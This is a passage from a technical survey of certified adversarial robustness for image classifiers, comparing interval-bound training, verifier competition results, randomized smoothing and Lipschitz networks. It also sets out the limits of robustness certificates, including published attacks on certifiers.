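| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
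| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 33.16% | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

The bounds on the students are tight. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the student's true robust accuracy is between 35.84% and 36.69%, so only 85 of the 10,000 test images are undecided. The verifier produced almost no information about the teachers. Melis and colleagues put the teachers' certified accuracy at approximately zero, because the verifier couldn't certify any of the first 10 images in any of the five settings within the time limit. This is a small sample, since a verifier that could certify a quarter of all test images would still fail on all of ten random images about 6% of the time. But the same result in all five settings makes a high certified accuracy unlikely.

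This tightness reduces accuracy. At 8/255, the student's accuracy is almost 20 percentage points below the teacher's on ordinary images and 5.3 points below it under attack. The gap on ordinary images would be larger if measured against another teacher the researchers tried, which reached 78.95% but produced a slightly worse student. The best adversarially trained networks, which are far larger and use much more training data, reach about 74% under attack.

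Whether the guarantee justifies the lost accuracy depends on the radius and the dataset. On MNIST, the student loses less than one percentage point of ordinary accuracy and gains a proof for at least 93% of the images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a developer would have to accept a classifier that is wrong on almost half of ordinary images and has no proof for nearly two-thirds of them.

Progress at the larger radius has also been slow. Plain IBP training, which dates from 2018, certifies 35.28% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 when carefully tuned, only about half a point less than AD-CERT. The newer methods help much more at small radii. They raise certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from 55.99% with plain IBP to 65.08%, and on TinyImageNet from 19.82% to 28.19%.

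SortNet, a network with a different design, beats AD-CERT on both measures at 8/255, certifying 40.39% of images and classifying 54.84% of ordinary images correctly. It replaces the usual weighted sums with calculations based on ℓ∞ distances, so no score can change by more than the largest change to any input value. If the correct class leads by more than twice the radius, the certificate follows immediately. But SortNet is not the best choice everywhere, as it certifies only 56.94% of images at 2/255 and 18.18% on TinyImageNet.

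Tuning can matter as much as a new training method. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained networks with MTL-IBP, an earlier method that uses the combined loss without a teacher. According to Ladner and colleagues, one of them classifies 83.54% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly and certifies 66.04% at 2/255, beating AD-CERT on both measures. At 8/255, AD-CERT certifies slightly more images (35.84% compared with 35.49%), but Kaulen's network is 3.5 points more accurate on ordinary images.

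Kaulen's results also show that verification is becoming a bottleneck. He ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each, and 2,994 ended without an answer. For a wider network at 2/255, the verifier certified 60.28% of images and ran out of time on another 14.33%. That network's true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6%, so a better verifier might raise its certified accuracy considerably without further training. For Melis and colleagues, also at 2/255, training the student took about seven hours and certifying the test images took three days.

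### Using certified training as a heuristic

Narrow intervals might also help a network withstand attacks, even if no one certifies it. De Palma and colleagues tested this idea on networks trained against single-step attacks. Such training takes little compute, but partway through, the network may suddenly lose its robustness to PGD, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. In one experiment at a perturbation radius of 8/255, accuracy under a multi-step attack fell to nearly zero about halfway through training.

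Adding an interval loss prevented the collapse. The researchers also developed ForwAbs, a penalty that takes less computation and limits how much the intervals can widen. It ignores the activation functions and multiplies the starting width by |W| at each layer, which takes only one extra run of the network. In the earlier example with x between 0.4 and 0.6, the starting width is 0.2 for each unit, and adding the two gives 0.4, which equals the width of IBP's output interval, [−0.1, 0.3].

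De Palma and colleagues then compared several training methods on a seven-layer network, using a longer training schedule. The table gives average accuracy under AutoAttack over five runs.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step PGD | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 6.15% |
| Five-step PGD | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% | 5.52% |
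| Single-step attack with noise | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 0.02% |
| The same attack with ForwAbs | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% | 4.31% |
| Intervals only | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 3.78% |

The most surprising result is in the last row, where training with intervals and no attacks beat ten-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 24/255. Intervals also certified 16.56% of the images, nearly all of the 16.73% that withstood the attack. The lead at 16/255 is too small to be clear, given the variation between runs.

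This is an advantage for certified training, but in a narrow setting. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a robust accuracy of 16.73% is not far above the 10% expected from random guessing. At the more common radius of 8/255, training only with intervals was about 11 points worse than ten-step PGD. On CIFAR-100, multi-step adversarial training did better even at 24/255. De Palma and colleagues suggest that more classes make the trade-off less favorable, and conclude that current methods have severe limitations on harder datasets.

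### Where exact proofs have worked

The best-known success is the verification of ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. It takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of the aircraft and scores five possible instructions. Verifiers check properties of these networks, each of which specifies a range of inputs and a condition that the scores must meet for every input in that range. They check four properties on all 45 networks and six others on one network each, for a total of 186 checks.

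When researchers first tried to answer these questions, some runs took days and others never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools answered all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved that the networks met 139 of the requirements and found counterexamples to the other 47. Each counterexample is a specific input on which a network fails, and a designer can use it to fix the network or reconsider the requirement.

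Having only five inputs helps a great deal, because a verifier can divide their ranges into many small boxes, and even crude bounds become accurate when the boxes are small enough. Agate, an unfinished tool that combines IBP with this kind of splitting, proved 85 of the 139 true properties. But halving the range of each of the 3,072 color values in a CIFAR-10 image once would produce 2^3072 boxes. For larger networks, tools usually split at unstable units instead.

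The competition's other results show how well exact methods work beyond ACAS Xu. The table gives the best result by any single tool on several of the 2026 tests, as Ladner and colleagues report.

| Test | Parameters per network | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety of control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
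| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Generated images of vehicles | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Simple image classifiers | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Tools answered 20 of 21 questions about image generators with up to 68 million parameters, because only five inputs could vary. For much smaller classifiers with hundreds or thousands of inputs, they left 28 of 180 questions undecided, although that test allowed only about 30 seconds per question on average. The winning tool answered only 38 of 60 questions in the hardest tests with Kaulen's certified networks. He had deliberately included questions that α,β-CROWN couldn't answer in 1,000 seconds.

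The aircraft-parts test is the most encouraging for industry. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, supplied networks that estimate how long a component will last. Besides resistance to small input changes, the tools had to check properties such as whether the estimate moves in a consistent direction as a sensor reading changes. Seven tools solved all 62 test problems.

α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions on the main track (about 94%). The runner-up, Vibecheck, answered 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, which suggests that building a competitive verifier no longer requires years of specialist programming.

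The 94% applies to the tests in the main track, not to neural networks in general. The participants voted on which tests to include, and the people who supplied the tests had often simplified the networks so that verifiers could handle them. The object-detection test, for example, replaced the main part of a standard system with a much smaller network.

The range of network sizes in the competition also didn't change between the 2025 and 2026 reports, running from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest networks are not necessarily the most complex. The two vision transformers, which use the same basic design as modern language models, have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers kept them small because transformers are hard to verify, and the test allows each color value to change by only 1/255.

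## Randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks

Bound propagation has to follow an allowed change to the input through every layer of a trained network, which becomes harder as networks grow. Randomized smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box. It runs the network on many copies of a picture, each with random noise added, and certifies the majority vote. Lipschitz networks avoid it because their design limits how quickly their scores can change, so a certificate takes a single run. Both methods usually measure changes by ℓ2 distance, and both have produced certificates for full-size ImageNet photographs.

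### From a vote to a radius

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier, called the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier. It adds independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to each color value in the picture. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier is most likely to give under this noise.

Nobody can calculate that probability exactly for a neural network, so Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, estimated it by sampling:

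1. Run the base classifier on a few noisy copies, such as 100, and note the most common class, for example "cat".
2. Run it on a much larger fresh set of copies, such as 100,000, and count how often it answers "cat".
3. From this count, calculate a lower confidence bound p on the true probability of "cat". With an error rate of 0.001, there is at most a 0.1% chance that p is too high.
4. If p is 1/2 or less, abstain. Otherwise, return "cat" with a certified radius of R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

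The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.90, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The sample size matters because p is a cautious bound rather than the observed share. If 90% of 1,000 copies are classified as "cat", p is about 0.87 and the radius is 0.56. With the same share of 100,000 copies, p is almost 0.90 and the radius is 0.63.

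This formula treats all the other classes as a single opponent. The general version uses the top class's probability p₁ and the runner-up's probability p₂:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

If "cat" has 60% of the vote and the runner-up 10%, the general formula gives a radius of 0.38 at σ = 0.5, while the two-class form gives 0.13. Cohen and colleagues still used the two-class form in their algorithm because it needs only one estimated probability.

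### Why the guarantee follows

If an attacker shifts a picture by δ, the cloud of noisy copies shifts by δ too. When the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much.

Cohen and colleagues worked out the most it can change. Of all the base classifiers that label at least a share p of the original cloud "cat", the one that loses the most votes has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the shift. After the shift, its share of "cat" votes is

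Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of the shift. With p = 0.90 and σ = 0.5, a shift of 0.4 lowers the number in brackets from 1.28 to 0.48, which leaves "cat" with 68% of the vote. A shift of 0.64 lowers it to zero, and the vote is tied. Every other base classifier does at least as well, so "cat" keeps its majority for any shift shorter than 0.64.

The bound is tight, meaning nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone, because the base classifier might have a flat boundary. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues, who first proposed smoothing as a provable defense, had proved a smaller radius for the same vote.

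The proof holds for a base classifier of any size or design. But the certificate is only useful if the classifier can recognize noisy pictures, and most can't because they weren't trained on any. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on pictures with the same level of noise that smoothing adds.

### What sampling costs

Even a perfect vote gives a limited radius. If all n copies are "cat", the best lower bound at error rate α is p = α^(1/n). For α = 0.001, this gives:

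| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound p | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.8σ |

A hundred times as much computation increases the certified radius by only about half, and reaching 4σ would take roughly 218,000 noisy copies. To certify much larger changes, the developer has to raise the noise level σ, which makes the pictures harder to recognize.

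Using 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet picture on a single graphics card. Predicting without certifying a radius is much faster. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, and accuracy was 65%.

The prediction algorithm abstains when the vote is too close, to avoid returning the wrong class, and it abstains more often with a small sample. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make abstention much more common by pushing the vote close to a tie, even within the certified radius. The certificate guarantees that the majority class stays the same, but a system using a small sample may still abstain.

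### The problem with ℓ∞ changes in high dimension

Smoothing works less well in the ℓ∞ threat model, where the attacker may change every color value slightly. If a picture with d color values has an ℓ2 radius of R, its ℓ∞ guarantee is only R/√d, which is about R/55 for CIFAR-10 and R/388 for a 224 by 224 ImageNet picture.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that, for a large class of noise distributions, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. Gaussian noise already matches that rate. Cohen and colleagues had suspected that another kind of noise might suit other distances better, and this result showed they were mostly wrong. Uniform noise inside an ℓ∞ ball, which might seem the natural choice, is worse than Gaussian noise, with a limit that shrinks as 1/d.

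*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) shows that certifying a fixed ℓ∞ radius requires the typical noise in almost every pixel to grow in proportion to √d, where d is the image's dimension. Since pixel values have a fixed range, the noise must eventually obscure the image as d increases.

Even for ℓ2 changes, randomized smoothing adds noise much larger than the changes it certifies against. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) points out that Gaussian noise moves an image by about σ√d, while the certified radius is around 4σ at best. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, the noise moves the image by about 194, and the certified radius is less than 2.

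Cohen and colleagues partly answered this by pointing out that a 224 by 224 photograph can tolerate more noise than a 56 by 56 version of the same scene, because neighboring pixels repeat much of the same information. Averaging each 4 by 4 block of pixels cuts the noise by a factor of four, and √d also grows by a factor of four from the smaller size to the larger. Extra resolution therefore need not shrink the ℓ∞ radius, but it doesn't enlarge it either.

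A better guarantee would need more information than the vote share. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proved that no smoothing method using only this number can achieve useful accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius on the order of 1/√d or larger. One response is double sampling, which also measures the vote under a second noise distribution. The survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) notes that this requires more computation, while methods that first reduce the picture to fewer dimensions can require less.

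### Removing the noise with a diffusion model

For ℓ2 changes, the main obstacle was the base classifier's poor accuracy on noisy images. Diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise, addressed this well. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) added noise to each image, cleaned it with an existing diffusion model, and passed the result to an existing classifier. The proof applies to the diffusion model and the classifier together as one base classifier, so it holds however well the cleaning works.

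A diffusion model normally removes noise over hundreds of steps, adding a little fresh noise at each one. Carlini and colleagues ran it once and took its first estimate of the clean picture. The estimates were blurry but faithful, while the full process produced sharp pictures with invented details that could mislead the classifier. A version that added no fresh noise did better than the single step, but it ran the model 35 times for each noisy copy.

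Training the denoiser on many noise levels also improved accuracy. In a CIFAR-10 test at σ = 0.5, an ordinary classifier labeled 60.1% of the denoised images correctly when the denoiser was trained only at that noise level, and 72.3% when it was trained on the full range.

The ImageNet results, on 1,000 randomly chosen pictures, show both the improvement and the limit from sampling:

| Noise level σ | Ordinary images | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 | At 3.0 |
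|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

With 10,000 copies per picture, the largest radius a vote can certify is 3.2σ, which is 0.8 for σ = 0.25 and 1.6 for σ = 0.5. The zeros beyond those radii result from this limit and don't show that every picture is fragile there.

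The diffusion method's 71.1% at radius 0.5 was 14 percentage points higher than the result of any earlier certified defense. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% at the same radius in 2019. The diffusion method lost this advantage for large changes. At radius 3, it certified 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method, because the denoiser tends to add content that wasn't in the original when a picture is very noisy.

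To address this, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, adjusted the noise during training to find the cleaned pictures that most confused the classifier, then trained the classifier on them. On 100 ImageNet pictures, they certified 74% at radius 0.5, 64% at radius 1 and 29% at radius 3, compared with 68%, 59% and 22% when training with ordinary random noise. With so few pictures, each figure could easily be off by several points.

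Noise still lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) started with a classifier that was 88.6% accurate without noise. With the one-step denoiser, accuracy on 250 pictures was 69.6% at σ = 1 and 46.8% at σ = 2. Their own method, which guides the diffusion model toward the original picture while keeping the guarantee, raised accuracy at σ = 2 only to 48.0%. They concluded that smoothing can still certify robustness only against small attacks.

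### The Lipschitz certificate

A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. For a classifier, the input is the picture and the output is the list of class scores. Let the margin be the top score's lead over the runner-up. If the constant is known, no change shorter than

margin / (√2 × L)

can alter the predicted class, when both distances are ℓ2.

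The √2 arises because an attacker can close the gap with the smallest change in the scores by lowering the top score and raising the runner-up by equal amounts. Suppose L = 1 and the scores are 1.9 for "cat" and 1.2 for "truck". The margin is 0.7, so the certified radius is 0.7/√2, or about 0.49. A score change of that length can lower "cat" by 0.35 and raise "truck" by 0.35, making both scores 1.55.

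Every ordinary feed-forward network without attention layers has a finite Lipschitz constant, but a useful bound on it is hard to find. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid bound, but the product soon becomes very large. Twenty layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a bound of about 3,325, and the margin of 0.7 would then certify a radius of only 0.00015.

Designers avoid this by holding every layer's constant at 1. They usually make each weight matrix W orthogonal, so that WᵀW is the identity matrix. Such a matrix rotates or reflects its input without stretching it, since ‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = ‖x‖². The product of the layers' constants is then 1 at any depth, as long as the activation functions don't stretch distances either.

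A Lipschitz constant of 1 makes the network easy to certify, but the margins may still be tiny. Training therefore rewards the network for giving the correct class a lead of at least √2 times the target radius. Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary network with a Lipschitz network on one CIFAR-10 picture. The ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but a change of only about 0.07 reduced it to zero. The Lipschitz network certified a radius of 0.24 around the same picture with a far smaller margin.

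### Smoothing is also a Lipschitz constraint

If p(x) is the probability that the base classifier outputs "cat" when noise is added to picture x, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is a Lipschitz function of x with constant 1/σ. This holds however erratic the base classifier is, because averaging over the noise removes sudden jumps.

With σ = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(p) can fall by at most 2 for each unit of ℓ2 distance. If p is 0.90, Φ⁻¹(p) starts at 1.28 and has to reach 0 before "cat" loses its majority. That takes a distance of at least 0.64, which is the same certified radius as before.

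A Lipschitz network imposes the limit through its weights, so its scores can be calculated exactly. Smoothing works with any base classifier and imposes the limit by averaging, but the average can't be calculated exactly, so its values must be estimated from samples.

### LipNeXt and the problem of scale

Lipschitz networks used to be small, mostly with no more than 32 million parameters, and did poorly on ImageNet. Much of the difficulty was in keeping their weight matrices orthogonal. Some methods add a penalty to the training loss, which leaves the matrices only approximately orthogonal. Others calculate an orthogonal matrix from unrestricted parameters, which adds computation to every training step.

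*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) changes the training step instead. An ordinary step adds a small correction to W, which makes W no longer orthogonal. LipNeXt multiplies W by a small rotation, which keeps it orthogonal. Calculating the rotation exactly requires a matrix exponential, which takes a lot of computation, but for small steps a few terms of a series are accurate enough. Once per pass through the training data, the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove accumulated errors.

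The network also needs a way to combine information from different parts of a picture. Most image networks use convolutions, which calculate weighted sums of neighboring pixels. Hu and colleagues proved that, for pictures that wrap around at their edges, a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the picture and, if the weight is −1, flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, some in each of four directions, and uses orthogonal matrices for the mixing. Without the shifts, accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

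This design allowed the researchers to train a network with 2 billion parameters on ImageNet. They trained separate versions for two radii:

| Network | Parameters | Radius | Ordinary images | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet with generated training images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
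| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At the small radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only half a percentage point higher than the best BRONet's, though LipNeXt used no generated images. Its gain at radius 1 is larger, but the earlier network was about forty times smaller. Comparing LipNeXt models of different widths gives clearer evidence that scale helps. On 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, certified accuracy rose steadily from 22.9% to 30.0% as layer width quadrupled.

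More training data also helps. On CIFAR-10, making LipNeXt larger eventually lowered certified accuracy because the network overfitted the small training set. With generated images added to the training set, a version with 512 million parameters classified 92.7% of ordinary images correctly and certified 81.7% at a radius of 36/255.

### Why standard attention is not Lipschitz

LipNeXt uses shifts partly because it can't use attention, the central operation in transformers. A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are patches of a picture or pieces of text. Attention replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights depend on products between pairs of tokens, so a small change to one token can change the output by any amount.

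Suppose the simplest version of attention receives three tokens, the numbers 0, t and −t. The first token's product with every token is 0, so it gives them equal weight, and its output, their weighted average, is 0. If an attacker raises the first token slightly, its product with t becomes positive and its product with −t becomes negative, which shifts weight toward t and moves the output in that direction. The output initially moves (1 + 2t²)/3 times as far as the input. This factor is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100, and no constant bounds it for every value of t.

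*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proved that standard dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant under any ℓp distance if its inputs are unbounded. The constant is finite if the inputs stay within a limited region, as pixel values do. But the known bounds grow with the number of tokens and the size of the inputs, according to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026). With a larger bound, robustness can be certified only against smaller perturbations.

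One substitute replaces the products with squared distances between tokens, but it is Lipschitz only if two of the weight matrices are identical, which makes the model less accurate. *LipsFormer* (2023) instead uses the angle between tokens and also replaces other unbounded parts of the transformer. With suitable settings, the Lipschitz constant of the whole network is at most e^κ, where κ is the constant of its most sensitive block. This bound is finite but can be large. If κ were 5, it would be 148, and a margin of 0.7 would certify a radius of about 0.003. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and consider Lipschitz attention more useful for stable training than for certification.

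Developers who want a Lipschitz certificate therefore have to give up the transformer, the design behind most leading models. Smoothing does not require this. The ImageNet classifier that Carlini and colleagues certified was a transformer, and researchers have adapted smoothing to language model prompts.

### Choosing between the two methods

Smoothing certifies many more pictures than Lipschitz networks do at the radii where researchers have tested both. On ImageNet at radius 1, the diffusion method from 2022 certified 54.3% of pictures, while LipNeXt certified 22.4%. The diffusion method also classified 77.1% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 41.0% for LipNeXt. Even Cohen and colleagues' original version of smoothing certified 37%. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% at radius 0.5 after fine-tuning their classifier, while the best LipNeXt model certified 55.8%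 at the easier radius of 108/255 (about 0.42). Some of smoothing's advantage comes from classifiers trained on far more pictures, but a smaller classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 still certified 63.8% at radius 0.5.

The Lipschitz method needs far less computation than smoothing because it produces a radius with every prediction from a single run. Certifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures by smoothing, with 100,000 noisy copies of each, takes a billion runs. At the 825 pictures per second that Carlini and colleagues reported, that takes two weeks on one high-end chip. Their ImageNet system took 1.5 seconds per run, so even if each run handled 32 copies at once, a certificate based on 10,000 copies would take almost eight minutes. A camera that has to react within a fraction of a second could use a Lipschitz certificate, but not one from smoothing.

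Hu and colleagues also object that smoothing's certificates are probabilistic. They consider even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate unacceptable in security-critical uses, and say that lowering it takes many more samples. But the formula for a unanimous vote suggests that the error rate can be lowered without more samples and with only a modest loss of radius. With 100,000 copies, reducing the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the largest radius from 3.81σ to 3.64σ, less than 5%. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to the error rate. The time needed to compute each certificate is a stronger objection.

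Lipschitz certificates can also be wrong, because many programs estimate a layer's constant with the power method, a repeated calculation that approaches the true value from below. If the program stops early, it underestimates the constant and reports a radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues add that LipNeXt uses low-precision arithmetic to save time, so whether its constant is really 1 depends on rounding both throughout training and in the final certificate.

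## What a robustness certificate does not cover

Even a certificate free of rounding errors may protect a system less than people expect. In the position paper *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". Cullen's group, which has developed certification methods itself, accepts the theorems and objects mainly to what people conclude from them.

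### A stable prediction can be wrong

The central argument has four steps:

1. A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that the model puts in a different class.
2. The model's answer may already be wrong. Researchers can check it against the known label of a test picture, but a deployed system has no such label.
3. If an attacker has changed a picture so much that it lies well inside the wrong class, the altered picture can have a certificate of its own.
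4. Both clean and attacked inputs can therefore have certificates, so a certificate alone doesn't show whether someone has tampered with an input.

Cullen and colleagues give the example of a smoothed classifier that ignores its input and always returns the same class with probability 0.75. With a noise level of σ = 0.5, every picture gets a certified radius of 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.75), or about 0.34. If the class is "cat", the classifier is right about only a tenth of CIFAR-10 pictures. The problem would be visible from its certified accuracy, which would also be 10%, but calculating that requires the true labels.

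Attacked inputs might still have smaller certified radii than clean ones, since many attacks stop just past the decision boundary. Cullen and colleagues call this a heuristic with no theoretical backing, and an earlier experiment shows how it can fail. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) designed an attack to produce a wrong class with a large certificate. It changes the picture by much more than the certified radius, but keeps the changes smooth and the color balance close to the original so that the picture still looks natural. Against randomized smoothing, it maximizes the wrong class's score over 400 noisy copies of the picture.

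The less restricted version of this attack succeeded on every picture for which the classifier gave an answer. The table shows the average certified radii.

| Dataset | Noise level σ | Natural pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
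| ImageNet | 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, anyone who trusted images with large certified radii would have trusted the attacked images more than the originals. The ImageNet results are weaker, but Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes to save computation. They stress that the certificates remain technically correct, because the original image lies outside the certified radius around the attacked one.

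Mangal and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to contradict this. They show that if a system abstains unless it can certify a radius of ε, any input it answers "is not an adversarial example". The proof assumes that the attacker can't move a picture further than ε. Suppose ε is 0.5 and an attacker moves a picture by 0.3. If the system certifies the altered picture, the original is within the certified radius and must have the same class, so the attack failed. If the attacker moves the picture by 5, the original is outside the radius and the theorem doesn't apply. Both results are correct, and they differ only in what they assume about the attacker.

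### Changes outside the certified distance

A certificate for one distance may guarantee very little in another. Cullen and colleagues generalize the conversion from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ that limits randomized smoothing. If an input has d values and a certified ℓp radius of r, the guaranteed ℓq radius is

min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) × r

A 224 by 224 color picture has 150,528 values, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 0.66/255, less than one step in an ordinary image file. An attacker who changes every color value by one step moves the picture an ℓ2 distance of about 1.5, which is outside the certificate. Covering changes of 8/255 to every value would require an ℓ2 radius of about 12.2, far more than smoothing can usefully certify on ImageNet.

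Converting an ℓ∞ certificate to an ℓ2 certificate also weakens the guarantee a lot. A certificate for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255, because an attacker limited by ℓ2 distance could put the whole change into one color value.

Many realistic attacks are large in every one of these distances:

- **Rotation and shifting.** If a picture contains one sharp edge between black and white from top to bottom, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes 224 pixels completely. The ℓ2 distance is about 26, though a person would hardly notice.
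- **Patches and objects.** Stickers have made classifiers read stop signs as speed limit signs, and patterned eyeglasses and T-shirts have fooled face recognition. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels covers less than 1% of the picture, but changing its values by 0.5 each produces an ℓ2 distance of about 17.
- **Color.** An attacker can change the hue or saturation of a whole picture while its shapes stay the same.

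Researchers can certify some of these changes separately. For rotation, they treat the angle as the quantity the attacker controls and prove that the predicted class stays the same for every angle in a range. Each kind of change needs its own proof, so an attacker can still use one that nobody has covered.

The opposite problem arises when a small change alters what a picture shows, as with the attacked horse images in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues. A certificate covering such a change would guarantee a wrong answer.

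### Errors in the certifiers

These limits apply even when the certifier works perfectly. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three flaws in a published certifier for Lipschitz networks. Klas Leino, Zifan Wang and Matt Fredrikson developed that certifier, and the three developers also co-wrote Mangal's defense of certification.

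The most serious flaw was in the power method for estimating each layer's Lipschitz constant. The program repeatedly divides a vector by its length, and adds 10⁻⁹ to the length to avoid dividing by zero. When a layer's weights are very small, this addition is no longer negligible and the estimate is too low. For a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, the program calculated a Lipschitz constant of about 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁵.

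To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained a digit classifier with no special robustness, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. These changes cancel out, so the network was as fragile as before, but the certifier now reported 98.42% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, the figure that Brau and colleagues cite. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test pictures, and the certifier had certified all 8,682 as robust.

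The second flaw was in how the program handled ties. If all the scores were equal, it certified the answer at any radius, even though a tie means the input is exactly on the decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such inputs. The third came from rounding, which led the program to calculate a Lipschitz constant of zero for networks with extremely small weights and then certify everything.

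Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code itself. Their program uses exact fractions and a method that approaches each layer's constant from above, so stopping early makes the certified radius smaller but never too large. On honestly trained networks, it gave almost the same results as the flawed program:

| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Flawed certifier | Verified certifier |
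|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.41% | 95.40% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 79.57% | 79.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.17% | 35.95% |

The flaws therefore matter most when the person who supplies the network or the input is dishonest, which is the situation certificates are meant for. So far, the repair is practical only for small networks. Calculating the constants for a CIFAR-10 network with 1,536 hidden units took 19 hours, although certifying each answer afterwards took about 8 milliseconds. The proof still treats the network as if it used exact arithmetic.

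### Rounding and the deployed network

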